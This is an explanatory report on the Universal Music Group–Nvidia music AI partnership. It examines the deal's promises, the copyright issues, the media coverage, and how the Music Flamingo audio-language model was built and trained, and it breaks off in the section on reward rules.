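# The Universal Music Group and Nvidia partnership on music AI

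## The two companies and the ideas behind the deal

On January 6, 2026, Universal Music Group (UMG), the world's largest music company, announced a research collaboration with Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. They plan to extend Music Flamingo, an Nvidia model that takes a song as input and describes it in words, so that listeners can find music in new ways. They also plan an incubator where musicians help design AI tools for making music. Both companies promised to protect artists' work, ensure attribution and respect copyright.

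How much those promises are worth depends on who owns the songs, what an AI model does with them, and what the companies mean by "attribution", which has two different meanings in this field.

### What Universal owns

Universal Music Group (UMG) earns most of its money from recordings. Its revenue between July and September 2026 was €3.394 billion, with about 75% from recorded music and 17% from music publishing (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Universal Music wächst im dritten Quartal zweistellig*). Merchandise brought in most of the rest. UMG reported revenue of €12.5 billion for 2025. The company trades on the Amsterdam stock exchange, and in May 2026 its board rejected a takeover bid of about $64 billion as too low (Lo Nostro, 2026, *Universal Music buys back part of Ackman’s Pershing stake*).

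Recording and publishing are separate businesses. A record label finances, releases and markets recordings, and UMG has more than a dozen labels, including Interscope, Motown and Def Jam. A music publisher manages songs as written works and collects money for their writers. Morningstar's *Universal Music Group NV* notes that UMG's publishing arm also represents songwriters who never record, or whose own records come out on other labels. UMG can therefore control the rights to a song without controlling any famous recording of it, or a recording without the song it is based on. The companies refer to UMG's "catalog" of millions of tracks, but that term doesn't show which rights UMG could license to Nvidia for each one.

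UMG also owns Abbey Road Studios in London and Capitol Studios in Los Angeles, where the companies intend to work with artists, songwriters and producers. It has an AI research group, MAML, which was already training its models on Nvidia's infrastructure before the deal. The announcement gives the group's full name as the Music & Advanced Machine Learning Lab, but Elio Quinton, UMG's vice president of artificial intelligence and the lab's founder, calls it the Music & Audio Machine Learning Lab.

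Quinton had also worked on testing models like Music Flamingo. With Weck, Manco and colleagues (2024), Quinton helped build *MuChoMusic*, a benchmark that compares models using the same 1,187 multiple-choice questions about 644 pieces of music. The five models they tested relied too much on the wording of the questions and too little on the sound. So someone at UMG knew, well before the Nvidia deal, that a model can give a plausible answer about a song while making little use of the audio.

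### What Nvidia supplies

Nvidia sells the processors that most AI developers use to train and run their models, along with the accompanying software. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centers. Its total revenue for that quarter was about eight times UMG's for all of 2025, at mid-2026 exchange rates. Fees from music software would be a tiny share of Nvidia's revenue. Its commercial interest is more likely in selling computing, since under the deal UMG will develop its own "AI-driven business and creative processes" on Nvidia's infrastructure.

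Nvidia also employs researchers who build and publish models. *Music Flamingo* (Ghosh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a music model built by a team from Nvidia and the University of Maryland. The team started from Audio Flamingo 3, an earlier Nvidia model for speech, music and other sounds, and used Parakeet, Nvidia's speech recognizer, to extract lyrics. Training took a month on 128 of Nvidia's most powerful chips, according to the University of Maryland's *Music-Savvy AI Built at UMD Could Help You Discover Your Next Favorite*.

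Nvidia also has a financial interest in AI-made music. In 2025 it invested in ElevenLabs, an audio company that sells a music generator, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG’s latest major AI partnership arrives via tech giant NVIDIA*.

### Two copyrights in one song

Two copyrights cover a recorded song such as "The Fate of Ophelia", a 2025 single by Taylor Swift, who wrote it with the Swedish producers Max Martin and Shellback. The composition right protects the music and lyrics, whoever performs them. The recording right protects one recorded performance, the track that listeners stream.

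Which of the two rights applies depends on how somebody else uses the song. A singer who records a cover version uses the composition and creates a new recording, with its own recording right. A film producer who wants Swift's own track in a scene needs permission under both rights. In the United States, a band that recreates the sound of the track from scratch does not infringe the recording right, because that right covers the captured sounds and not imitations. If the band also plays the melody, it still needs permission for the composition. The rule on imitation matters for AI because a generator can produce something that closely resembles a record without containing any piece of it. The owner of the recording may then have a weak claim over the output and a stronger one over the copies the developer made for training.

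Songwriters hold the composition right at first and usually transfer it, or its management, to a publisher. Performers' contracts usually give the recording right to the label. Swift is an exception, because under a 2018 contract with UMG she owns her new recordings and UMG releases them. A rightsholder is whoever controls a copyright, which is very often a company and not the artist. One stated aim of the Nvidia deal is "rightsholder compensation". A payment to UMG would meet that aim as worded, and how much of it each musician received would depend on their contract.

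A licence is a rightsholder's permission to use a work in specified ways, normally for money. Permission to stream a song, for example, does not necessarily include permission to train a model on it, and a licence from a label does not cover the publisher's share of the song. In September 2026 Universal Music Group announced a new kind of licence with ElevenLabs, for a platform where fans will remix and mash up tracks by participating artists.

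Developers who copy music without a licence often invoke fair use, the US rule that permits some copying of protected work without permission. Judges weigh four things:

- the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it does something new with the work
- the nature of the work
- how much of it the user copied
- what the use does to the market for the original

Courts have no formula for combining the fair use factors. Fair use is also a defence, so a developer who relies on it may not learn whether it holds until a rightsholder sues. Other jurisdictions have different rules. In the European Union, for instance, an exception lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for data mining, unless the rightsholder has reserved that use.

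### Describing music and producing it

Music Flamingo is an audio-language model, which takes sound and text as input and answers in text. Its encoder converts the sound into a sequence of numerical codes, one for every 40 milliseconds, so a four-minute song becomes about 6,000 codes. A language model then processes those codes together with a written question, such as "What key is this in?", and produces the answer piece by piece, as a chatbot does.

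An encoder-only model is simpler and does not generate text. It places sounds and phrases in a shared numerical space, where the phrase "slow piano waltz" is close to recordings that fit it. That is enough for a basic search engine. A model that generates text can also explain what is in a song, and the companies' plans for discovery depend on that ability.

Researchers call this kind of work music understanding, which means analyzing and describing existing music, whether or not a machine experiences it. For "The Fate of Ophelia", Music Flamingo gave a tempo of 125 beats per minute and the key of F major, described Swift's voice as having a "bright and breathy timbre", and summarized the lyrics as a story of rescue and transformation.

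Music generation works in the opposite direction, with the user of a service such as Suno or Udio typing a description and getting new audio.

The difference between describing music and generating it matters legally and commercially. A written description of "The Fate of Ophelia" doesn't substitute for the song, but a generated synth-pop track can take a place on a playlist or in an advertisement that a human recording would otherwise have filled. This can be the kind of market harm that counts against fair use, so the developer of a model that describes music has an easier case on that factor.

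Lyrics complicate this because they are part of the composition, so a model that transcribes them reproduces protected text. UMG and Nvidia list lyric transcription in several languages among Music Flamingo's strengths, and Ghosh and colleagues printed a sample caption that quotes lines from the song it describes. Unlike a remark about tempo, a full transcript could compete with the lyrics that publishers license to websites and streaming services.

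The two kinds of model are much more alike in their inputs. To train either one, a developer has to copy recordings, store them and run them through the model. Ghosh and colleagues collected about three million full-length songs. Most commercial songs carry both copyrights, so the question of permission arises twice for each song, however harmless the model's output may be.

Richard Kerris, Nvidia's vice president for media, referred to "extending" Music Flamingo with UMG's catalog, but the companies did not specify in their announcement what that would involve. It could mean fine-tuning, which is further training of the existing model on more specialized data, in this case UMG's recordings. This would change the model itself, and whatever it learned from UMG's artists would stay in it for later uses. Or UMG could run the finished model over its catalog without changing it and store the descriptions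 in a database for a search tool.

A model that describes music can also help to build one that generates it. Music generators learn from recordings paired with texts, and a good captioning model can write those texts. Ghosh and colleagues note that better captions help to train generative models. Their own captions average about 450 words and are far more detailed than the one-line summaries in older datasets. GAMMA, the Maryland laboratory that helped to develop Music Flamingo, describes it as a system for "music understanding and generation", although the technical paper presents it as a model for understanding. None of this shows that Nvidia or UMG has used Music Flamingo to build a generator. Still, the claim that it only describes music is less reassuring than it sounds, particularly in a deal that also includes creation tools.

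### Two meanings of attribution

In the music business, attribution usually means crediting the people who made a piece of music. For "The Fate of Ophelia", they are Swift, Martin, Shellback and the others who worked on the record. Credits can be wrong or missing, and mistakes cost people money, but there is a correct answer and somebody usually knows it, so better record-keeping can fix most of the errors.

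In machine learning, the word often refers to training-data attribution, or estimating which training songs influenced a given output of a model. If a user asks a generator for a bright synth-pop song about a drowned heroine, there is no record of whether Swift's single shaped the result, or by how much compared with thousands of other pop songs in the training set. The people who built the model do not know either.

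In principle, researchers could measure a song's influence on a model's output by removing the song from the training set, retraining the model from scratch, and seeing how much the output changes. At Music Flamingo's scale, with three million songs and a month per training run, testing each song once on the same hardware would take 250,000 years. Researchers therefore use approximations, each of which can be wrong.

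Resemblance between a song and a model's output doesn't measure how much the song influenced the model. Two songs can sound alike because both follow the conventions of their genre, and a song can influence a model without any single output resembling it.

A company could deliver perfect credits without any training-data attribution, but only training-data attribution would help divide money among musicians according to how much their work influenced a generator's output. The companies' phrase, "proper attribution of music-based content", could mean either, and Music Business Worldwide noted that they gave no technical details. The University of Maryland article suggests that someone is considering training-data attribution, which is the harder problem. At the time, Sreyan Ghosh, the Music Flamingo paper's lead author, was brainstorming with colleagues about how to detect AI-generated music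 and identify the copyrighted songs it borrows from.

### Four promises

The announcement comes down to four promises, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

The first promise is better discovery. Streaming services now rely heavily on listening behavior. For example, people who play Taylor Swift also tend to play Sabrina Carpenter, so the service suggests Carpenter. UMG and Nvidia expect a model that analyzes the music itself to work better for listeners and for new artists with few plays. A model could describe a song accurately and still recommend it to the wrong people, so testing this promise requires evidence about listeners as well as the model.

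The companies also promised creation tools that artists help to design, as an "antidote" to what they call AI slop, meaning generic, mass-produced AI output. The test of this promise is how much say the musicians in the incubator have, and whether they can change or stop a tool they dislike.

The third promise is protection with attribution. Attribution could mean giving credit, which mostly requires good data, or tracing the influence of training songs, which requires methods that work on real music at the scale of a commercial catalog.

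The last is respect for copyright, which applies both to the recordings already used to build Music Flamingo and to anything UMG supplies from now on. Judging it requires knowing where and on what legal basis Nvidia got the earlier recordings, and whether artists in UMG's catalog, as well as UMG itself, can refuse the use of their music.

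## What the companies announced and what they have reported since

Most of what outsiders know about the deal still comes from the press release of January 6, 2026. The release is good evidence of what the two companies intend, and artists and investors can later hold them to the promises in it, but it offers little evidence that a model works well. Outsiders also can't tell from it whether the contract contains strict safeguards that the companies kept private, or hardly any.

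### The January release, part by part

Some sentences in the release that Universal Music Group issued commit the companies to doing something. Others state a goal, and many simply describe Music Flamingo, often in the present tense, as if fans could already use it. The main statements sort like this:

| Part of the deal | Commitment | Aim | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Extend Music Flamingo, as work already in progress | Transform how fans find music | The model handles songs of up to 15 minutes and beats leading models on more than ten benchmarks |
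| Fan engagement | Nvidia will ask UMG and its artists for feedback on products | Bring artists and fans closer, and help new artists find listeners | Music Flamingo gives artists tools to analyze, describe and share their music |
| Artist incubator | Set up an incubator where musicians co-design and test AI tools | Empower artists and counter AI slop | Hands-on work with artists leads to more original and authentic results |
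| Protection and attribution | Look for new ways to use AI for both, and apply "safeguards" | Protect artists' work and credit or trace it properly | None |
| UMG's own computing | UMG will develop AI processes on Nvidia's infrastructure | Train them "responsibly" | UMG's research lab had already trained models there |

The companies said little that was firm about music discovery. They wrote that they "are extending" Music Flamingo, so work had presumably begun by January, but they set no target for completing it. Most of the announcement's passage on discovery describes the model that Nvidia's researchers had published two months earlier, without UMG's involvement. Richard Kerris of Nvidia went further and predicted that listeners would be able to explore a music catalog "like an intelligent universe" through conversation. Most people stream music through services that UMG does not run,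 such as Spotify, and the companies named no service that would offer this feature.

The passage on fan engagement contains no commitment. The closest the companies come to one is further down, where Nvidia says it will obtain "in-depth feedback" from UMG and its artists. That gives artists less than consent or control would, because a developer can ignore feedback. The companies also expect the same technology to help both established artists and newcomers. This is possible if fans listen more overall, but recommending a newcomer takes a recommendation away from a star, and the companies didn't explain how they would balance the two.

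The incubator is the clearest new commitment, since UMG and Nvidia wrote that they "will establish" it. They didn't say how many musicians will take part, who will choose them, whether they will earn anything, or when the work starts. They also plan "creative laboratories", partly at UMG's studios, with input from labels and publishers as well as musicians, but didn't make clear how these relate to the incubator. A label and a songwriter could want quite different things from an AI tool, so it matters who makes the final decisions.

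The release gives surprisingly little space to protecting artists. It has headed passages on discovery, fan engagement and creation tools, and Music Week's *UMG teams with tech giant Nvidia on responsible AI for music* lists the same three as the areas the agreement covers. Protection and attribution appear in one sentence of the introduction and in a quote from Kerris, and the two passages promise different things. In the introduction, the companies undertake to "pursue new approaches" to protecting artists with AI, which could mean a tool that finds infringing songs on other companies' services. Kerris was talking about the extended Music Flamingo, and promised "safeguards that protect artists' work, ensure attribution, and respect copyright". This sounds more like limits on the companies' own model, and they could deliver either the limits or the new approaches without the other.

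UMG's commitment to use Nvidia's infrastructure is the easiest to meet, because UMG was already doing so. The companies promised that UMG's new AI processes would be "responsibly trained", but gave no definition that an outsider could check. Lucian Grainge, UMG's chairman and chief executive, praised Nvidia's "commitment to responsible AI principles", but the release does not list those principles.

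### What the companies left out

The release omits most of the terms that would show how the deal works:

- The companies gave no price and did not state who pays whom. UMG could be buying computing from Nvidia, Nvidia could be paying for access to music, or they could be exchanging one for the other.
- They gave no duration. Grainge later told investors that it was "a multi-year partnership", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge talks AI strategy, Downtown, D2C, superfans, and more* (2026).
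- They didn't mention exclusivity. Universal called the collaboration the first of its kind, as Bloomberg's *Universal Partners With Nvidia on AI Music Creation, Discovery* (2026) reported, but that does not stop Nvidia from making a similar deal with another label.
- They did not state whether UMG's recordings may train Nvidia's models.
- They did not state who will own the extended model, or whether Nvidia may offer it to other customers.
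- They announced no opt-in rule for artists.
- They gave no launch date for any product or for the incubator.
- They did not describe the safeguards.

The omissions about training and ownership matter most. If UMG only runs the finished model over its catalog, Nvidia gains little from the recordings, and artists have less reason to worry about who owns the model. If Nvidia trains the model on UMG's recordings and owns the result, it could keep selling the model after the partnership ends, even though UMG's artists helped to make it.

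UMG's general policy is not to license any model that uses an artist's voice, or generates new songs incorporating the artist's existing ones, without the artist's consent. Grainge stated this in an October 2025 memo to staff, which Music Business Worldwide quoted in its report on the Nvidia deal. A model that only describes songs does neither, so UMG could supply recordings for one under this policy without asking the artists. The policy would apply to some of the creation tools that could come out of the incubator.

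None of this shows that the terms are bad. Companies rarely publish their contracts, and two partners may announce research before they have settled who owns what. But UMG was more specific about its September deal with ElevenLabs. It called the deal a "multi-year licensing agreement" and announced in advance what the remix platform would do and which company would launch it. The product still had no name or release date, according to ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026). The difference in detail suggests that the Nvidia deal was at an earlier stage when the companies announced it, though they may just have chosen to disclose less.

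### Errors in the coverage

Some journalists filled these gaps with details that the companies had not announced. Three days after the release, TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia and UMG team up on ‘ethical AI’ for music* (2026) reported a plan to train Music Flamingo on UMG's library of "more than 3 million tracks". The companies had written only of "extending" the model and of a catalog of "millions of tracks".

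The figure may come from the model's original training set, which was about that size. Other published figures for that set range from two million to more than four million, and none of them measures UMG's catalog.

Electron Libre (2026) also described Music Flamingo as trained on UMG's catalog. This is wrong about the model that existed in January, which predates the deal, but may turn out to be right about the extended model. The reading is understandable because the release's subtitle refers to "drawing from" the catalog. SoundGuys' *Universal Music Group signs new AI music discovery and creation deal* (2026) was more careful and noted that it was unclear how the model would work with the catalog.

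SoundGuys, however, called the deal a joint venture, as did ArtistDirect's *AI Music Ecosystem Expands as Major Labels, Streaming Platforms, and Legal Firms* (2026) seven months later. A joint venture is normally a business that two companies own together, sharing its profits and losses. UMG and Nvidia announced a "collaboration" and a "strategic relationship", but no shared company. The error matters because it suggests that UMG owns part of whatever the two companies build, and they have not disclosed whether it does.

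In its September article on ElevenLabs, ArtistDirect listed Nvidia among the companies with which UMG had signed "licensing deals". If that is accurate, UMG has given Nvidia permission to use at least some of its music. But this is weak evidence, because ArtistDirect mentioned Nvidia only in passing, without details, and the companies did not use the word "licensing" in January.

According to the release, UMG agreed to help extend the model and to do research with Nvidia, which falls short of putting the model into use. Even GAMMA, one of the model's developers, overstated the agreement when it announced that UMG was adopting the technology.

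### The record from March to November 2026

UMG's March results, two detailed accounts of its earnings call that month and two University of Maryland articles from the spring do not mention a finished product, a first group of incubator musicians or a joint research paper. The evidence for the rest of the year is thinner because it does not include Nvidia's conferences, filings and posts, UMG's annual report or the full text of UMG's later quarterly results. Either company may have announced something in those sources.

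The March results covered 2025, before the January announcement, so they could not have shown much progress. Universal Music Group listed its AI partners that year as Udio, Klay Vision, SoundPatrol, Stability AI and Splice. SoundPatrol works to protect artists from copyright infringement by AI music generators, which overlaps with what Nvidia promised in January, so any protection tool Universal releases will not necessarily be a result of the Nvidia deal.

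On the March 5 earnings call, Grainge told investors that the Nvidia partnership would create "significant win-win potential in market-led solutions", Music Business Worldwide reported. He also repeated Kerris's January statement about safeguards, apparently without explaining how they would work. Complete Music Update's *Lucian is the hostess with the mostess* (2026) reports Grainge quoting Nvidia as wanting the catalog to be "exploited" like an intelligent universe, but the release and Music Business Worldwide's account of the call both use the word "explored".

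An openly mocking article in Complete Music Update pointed out that none of the partnerships Grainge listed, with Udio, Stability AI, Klay Vision, Splice and Nvidia, had produced a product, a public launch date or a revenue forecast. The only AI income UMG had confirmed was a payment from an unnamed AI music platform in the last quarter of 2025, before UMG announced the Nvidia deal.

Michael Morris, an analyst at Guggenheim, asked on the call whether new companies or existing streaming services would bring AI tools to listeners, and whether the services already had the rights to launch them. The rights question matters for the discovery plans because a service would probably need UMG's permission to build Music Flamingo's descriptions into its app. Grainge mentioned Nvidia and said he was "extremely encouraged" by what he had seen, but neither account of the call contains a clear answer about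 rights. He also said he wanted UMG to be at "every single dinner party that there is around town", which is hard to reconcile with an exclusive deal.

Grainge told investors that consumer research had informed the AI deals. UMG had surveyed 28,000 people in 13 countries. Among those open to AI in music, the most popular idea was personalized playlists or other customization, at 35%. It is also the closest to what UMG and Nvidia plan. But Complete Music Update found in UMG's slides that only 8,988 respondents were open to AI in music. If the 35% refers to that group, that is about 3,100 people, or 11% of everyone surveyed. UMG did not present the wording of the questions. The survey is some evidence of demand, but not evidence that the service would change listening for "billions of fans", as the January release claims in its title.

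The most informative update on the model came from the University of Maryland's *Music-Savvy AI Built at UMD*. Sreyan Ghosh, the model's lead author, was about to graduate and join Nvidia full-time to continue working on it, so Nvidia was evidently still investing in the model. His team was also due to present its paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine learning conference. The paper describes the original model and did not come out of the UMG deal. The university still described the incubator as something that the companies "will establish".

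Ghosh also went beyond the discovery plans in the release. He imagined streaming services that use AI to choose songs for a listener's taste and mood, and to generate the perfect song if it does not exist. He said they should generate songs ethically. This was his personal prediction, and neither company has adopted it as a goal of the partnership. Still, musicians deciding whether to trust the project may want to know that a leading developer of the model sees generated songs as a possible next step. On May 20, Dinh (2026), in *Model Musician*, described Music Flamingo as "one beat closer to reaching your devices", but named no product, date or streaming service.

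By the autumn, the AI slop that the companies had promised to counter was a bigger problem for UMG. In March, Michael Nash, its chief digital officer, had put AI uploads at 60,000 tracks a day and told investors that they were not materially reducing UMG's revenue. After the third-quarter results, Grainge put the figure at more than 90,000, up from about 10,000 at the start of 2025, and conceded that it was growing faster than the protective measures. According to *Lucian Grainge lobt Frank Briegmann vor internationalen Investoren* (Schlinger, 2026), AI acts made as many as five of the top ten blues albums on some large streaming services, without clear labels.

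Grainge's main proposal was to change how streaming services pay, so that AI tracks made unethically are never paid on the same basis as music with real and lasting demand. He also pointed to progress on labeling and in legal disputes. UMG can pursue all of this without Nvidia. The incubator might help musicians make better records, but it would not stop people from uploading AI-generated tracks by the thousands.

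## How Music Flamingo was built

Music Flamingo is the only part of the deal that outsiders can examine in detail, because Ghosh and colleagues published a technical paper on it in November 2025 and Nvidia has put the trained model online. The team started from an existing model and trained it on music, mostly using descriptions generated by other software. The model's knowledge of music therefore depends on the quality of those descriptions, and some of the published examples contain mistakes that a music student would catch.

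### From sound to text

A small adaptor connects Music Flamingo's encoder to its language model by converting the encoder's codes into the format that the language model uses for words. The encoder, AF-Whisper, comes from *Audio Flamingo 3* (Goel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which trained it on speech, music and other sounds together. The language model is Qwen2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The complete system has about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

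According to the model's documentation by Ghosh and colleagues, the software reduces the song to a single channel with 16,000 samples per second and cuts it into 30-second windows. It measures the strength of different frequencies every 10 milliseconds, which gives 3,000 measurements per window. The encoder halves that number twice, leaving 750 codes, or one for every 40 milliseconds.

Reducing a song to one channel removes the difference between the left and right speakers. Yet when Ghosh and colleagues asked Music Flamingo to describe "Ai Se Eu Te Pego", a Brazilian hit by Michel Teló, its answer placed the accordion "slightly left". A single channel doesn't contain that information, so the placement must have been a guess, probably because the model's training captions routinely describe a stereo mix. Such guesses might matter to a producer using the model to study a mix, though listeners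 looking for a song are unlikely to care.

The team also tested how much musical information the encoder's codes retain by training a very simple classifier on them. The classifier picked the right genre for 91% of tracks but the right key for 41%. With codes from MERT, an encoder designed for music, it did worse on genre (79%) and better on key (56%). Ghosh and colleagues suspect that AF-Whisper's training on captions explains the gap, because captions mention a song's genre far more often than its key. They plan for a future version to try an encoder that preserves more low-level detail.

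### Longer songs and time stamps

Audio Flamingo 3 could handle about 10 minutes of audio and had a context of 8,192 tokens. The context is the longest sequence the language model can process, and a token is one unit of that sequence, such as a short word or an audio code. The team wanted to train on songs of up to 20 minutes with long captions, so it extended the context to about 24,000 tokens. The longer context needed much more memory, so the team split the model across its chips.

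The published limits are not quite consistent. At 25 codes per second, 24,000 tokens hold 16 minutes of sound with no room for text, which roughly matches the 15 minutes that UMG and Nvidia advertised. A 20-minute piece needs 30,000 codes. Even the 10 minutes of Audio Flamingo 3 need 15,000, nearly twice its stated context. The token limits may apply only to text, since Ghosh and colleagues list separate maximums of 24,000 tokens for text and 20 minutes for audio on the model's information page. They also warn there that the first public version cuts off anything after 10 minutes. A newer version, apparently from January 2026, accepts 20 minutes. Most pop songs fit within either limit, but a long symphonic movement may not.

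The model also needs to know where in the song each code belongs. Language models usually get this information from rotary position embeddings, a method that rotates the numbers in each code by an angle that depends on the code's place in the sequence. Music Flamingo adds a variant, rotary time embeddings, in which the angle depends on the time in seconds. For code number i, the two angles are:

- Position: θ = −2π · i
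- Time: θ = −2π · τᵢ, where τᵢ = 0.04 · i seconds

Code 1,500, for example, gets a time of 60 seconds. The software also multiplies the angle by a different frequency for each part of the code. Without that step, the position formula would always give a whole number of full turns and leave the code unchanged. The fast-turning parts help distinguish moments that are close together, and the slow-turning parts help distinguish moments that are far apart, such as the first verse and the last chorus.

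Rotary time embeddings come from *OMCAT* (2024), a project on video and sound led by Arushi Goel, who also co-led Music Flamingo. They were more obviously useful there because the time between video frames can vary. Music Flamingo's codes always come 40 milliseconds apart, so the time in seconds is the position multiplied by 0.04. The embeddings may help with music because the encoder processes each 30-second window separately, and the time stamps show where each window falls in the whole song.

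*OmniVinci* (2025), which describes another model for video and sound, criticized the method as too sensitive to small changes in time stamps and weak at capturing large ones. Small fluctuations hardly arise with evenly spaced codes, but large gaps matter in a 15-minute piece. Ghosh and colleagues did not report comparing Music Flamingo with and without the time embeddings, so it is unknown how much the embeddings contribute. The first public version runs on the code for Audio Flamingo 3, which suggests that it may not include them.

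### The stages of training

The team trained the model in four stages, and each one started from the result of the stage before:

| Stage | Main training material | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Improved base | 30 million examples from Audio Flamingo 3, plus more speech and older music datasets | Follow lyrics in many languages and several voices at once |
| Music training | MF-Skills, the team's new collection of captions and questions, plus the older music datasets | Describe whole songs and answer questions about them |
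| Reasoning warm-up | MF-Think, a smaller set of examples with written reasoning | Write out a chain of thought before answering |
| Reinforcement learning | MF-Skills and MF-Think | Make high-scoring answers more likely |

The team first trained the model on more speech, because singing is harder to transcribe than talking and Audio Flamingo 3 was weak at both foreign languages and overlapping voices. They added thousands of hours of multilingual speech, along with recordings of meetings and telephone calls in which people talk over each other. The team reasoned that a model that can separate speakers in a meeting would handle a duet better.

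For this stage, the team lists 500 hours of speech from a dataset called MUST, but cites a paper about tracking objects in drone footage. The team presumably confused two datasets with the same name. The mistake would not affect the model, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check what data went into it.

Music Flamingo was trained on 128 Nvidia A100 chips, a design from 2020. The University of Maryland described them as Nvidia's most powerful, but Nvidia had since replaced them with faster ones. A large record company could therefore afford to repeat this kind of training. The collection of labelled songs is harder to reproduce.

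### Labelling the songs

Nobody had written detailed descriptions of millions of full-length songs, so the team automated the work:

1. Existing music models wrote short captions for 30-second segments. Ghosh and colleagues kept them short to limit invented details.
2. Standard analysis programs extracted the facts. Madmom found the beat, Essentia the key and Chordino the chords, while Parakeet, Nvidia's speech recognizer, transcribed the lyrics.
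3. A language model combined the short captions and the extracted facts into a long caption covering everything from tempo to cultural context. The team also had a model write questions and answers about the songs.
4. Another AI model, which could process audio as well as text, checked the results, and the team kept only those it rated as high quality.

The published caption for "925", a song by the indie band Aimless Crusade, is an example of the output. It is the only available record of how the song was processed, but much of its content can be matched to a step. The genre, indie rock, and the remarks about clean and slightly distorted guitars probably came from the short captions. The analysis programs supplied the tempo of 88 beats per minute, the key of C♯ major, a list of chords and the chorus lyrics, about working "5 to 9, 9 to 5". The language model turned all this into several paragraphs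 on overwork and a fading relationship, and the caption passed the final check.

The caption should have been corrected before it was used. It calls C♯ minor the "relative minor" of C♯ major, but the relative minor, which uses the same notes as the major key, is A♯ minor. C♯ minor has the same home note but a different scale. The caption also treats A♭7 as an unusual, bluesy chord from outside the key, although on a keyboard it is the same chord as G♯7, the most ordinary source of tension in C♯ major. It also names the singer, which nobody could learn from the sound alone. Ghosh and colleagues call such captions "ground truth", the correct answers for training, so the model was trained on these mistakes as if they were correct.

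The finished model's output also shows traces of this process. The language model that wrote the captions sometimes noted that it had no time signature to work with. Music Flamingo copied this kind of remark, which makes sense only for a writer working from supplied information. Its description of "Ai Se Eu Te Pego" includes the remark "No time-signature information was supplied", although the model was given only the song and a request to describe it.

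Music Flamingo also seems to have learned the rounding of the beat-finding program. It gave a tempo of exactly 130.43 beats per minute for both "La fille", a French pop song by Louane, and "Trava u doma", a Soviet rock song by Zemlyane. A musician would write 130. But 130.43 is 60 seconds divided by 0.46, and the model's tempos for other songs, such as 93.75 and 157.9, also correspond to beats spaced in whole hundredths of a second. With that spacing, the possible tempos closest to 130.43 are almost three beats per minute away, so the decimals suggest far more precision than the method has. The method is precise enough for playlists, but not for a DJ trying to match two tracks.

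The team produced the questions in a similar way. It first looked for Audio Flamingo 3's weaknesses on public benchmarks, including MuChoMusic, which UMG's Quinton had helped build. It then had a model write questions on five skills, including following events over time, analyzing harmony and understanding lyrics. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but it also makes the training more similar to the tests.

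The instructions were to write 12 to 20 questions per song. The final total was 1.8 million, less than one per song, so either the filter must have rejected most of the questions or the team must have written questions for only some of the songs.

Ghosh and colleagues also repaired older datasets. In one case they corrected a tempo from 140 to 120 and added the key and a summary of the lyrics. They also made multiple-choice questions harder to guess. One question about genre offered jazz, classical, rock and spoken word, and spoken word stood out because it is not a genre of music. The team added similar options, such as an audiobook excerpt and a podcast introduction, so that it no longer stood out. This addresses the main weakness that MuChoMusic had exposed, which was that models answered from the wording of the question.

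Nvidia's project page and the paper differ on how much of this work humans did. On the project page, Ghosh and colleagues credit "expert annotators" with writing the captions and questions, and mention spot checks by experts. According to the paper, language models did the writing and an AI model did the filtering. The paper is the more reliable account because it includes the instructions given to the language models. It mentions musicians, but as judges of the finished model.

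### Teaching the model to reason

A caption like the one for "925" requires several connected judgments, for example that the chords are in a minor key and the lyrics are about regret, so the mood is sad. Ghosh and colleagues built MF-Think to get Music Flamingo to write out such steps before its answer. It contains about 117,000 questions and 59,000 captions, each with a chain of thought of up to 250 words.

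The reasoning used to train Music Flamingo came from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. It received the finished caption or answer, together with the extracted facts, and generated reasoning that could have led to that result. The instructions required a text "written as if listening to the track directly, not using metadata", but gpt-oss-120b accepts only text and could not process the music. Ghosh and colleagues write that they gave it audio when choosing the hardest questions, which cannot be right.

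In one example, the question is which chord the band plays just before the first full chorus of "Gidenler Dönmez", by the Turkish singer Emel Sayın. The answer is D. In the accompanying reasoning, the bass settles on D, the guitars play a major chord, and the tension resolves into the minor home chord of the chorus. A trained musician might explain the answer this way, but the writer already had the answer and was justifying it.

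The team split each chain of thought into steps and used the version of Music Flamingo from after the music training to check each step against the audio. They discarded chains in which more than 30% of the steps failed and rewrote those with smaller errors. No other stage checked the reasoning against the audio. However, the checker had learned from the same captions, so it would tend to approve the same mistakes.

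For UMG, this means a listener who asks why a song matches a request would get a plausible musical explanation, but not necessarily the real reason for the match. Nvidia has since released the reasoning version as a separate model, so a discovery service could leave it out.

### How the rewards work

In the last stage, the model practised on questions and captions while software scored its attempts. The team used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training language models in mathematics. For each question the model writes a group of answers, five in this case. GRPO makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Each answer's advantage, which determines how strongly and in which direction the training pushes, is:

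Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₅)) / std(r₁, …, r₅)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the five rewards differ.

Suppose Music Flamingo answers the question about "Gidenler Dönmez" five times, with D, D, F, Gm and Cm. The correct answer is D. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the five rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.4 and their standard deviation is about 0.49. The two correct answers each get an advantage of (1 − 0.4) / 0.49, or about +1.22, and the three wrong ones each get (0 − 0.4) / 0.49, or about −0.82.

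Ghosh and colleagues printed a formula that subtracts the highest reward in the group instead of the mean. In the example, this would give the correct answers an advantage of 0 and the wrong ones −2.04, so the training would push the model away from wrong answers without ever directly reinforcing a right one. The formula is almost certainly a misprint, because the same passage describes the method as standard GRPO and refers to the "average reward". *Part I* (2025), a comparison of techniques for this kind of training, gives the standard formula with the mean. Only the team's training code could show which formula they used.

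GRPO also has a known bias. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never answers correctly, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If only one of the five answers about the Turkish song were correct, its advantage would be 2.0 instead of 1.22.

To keep training stable, GRPO limits how much a single update can change the probability of an answer. It also subtracts a penalty when the model drifts too far from its starting point.

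The rewards themselves came from three simple rules:

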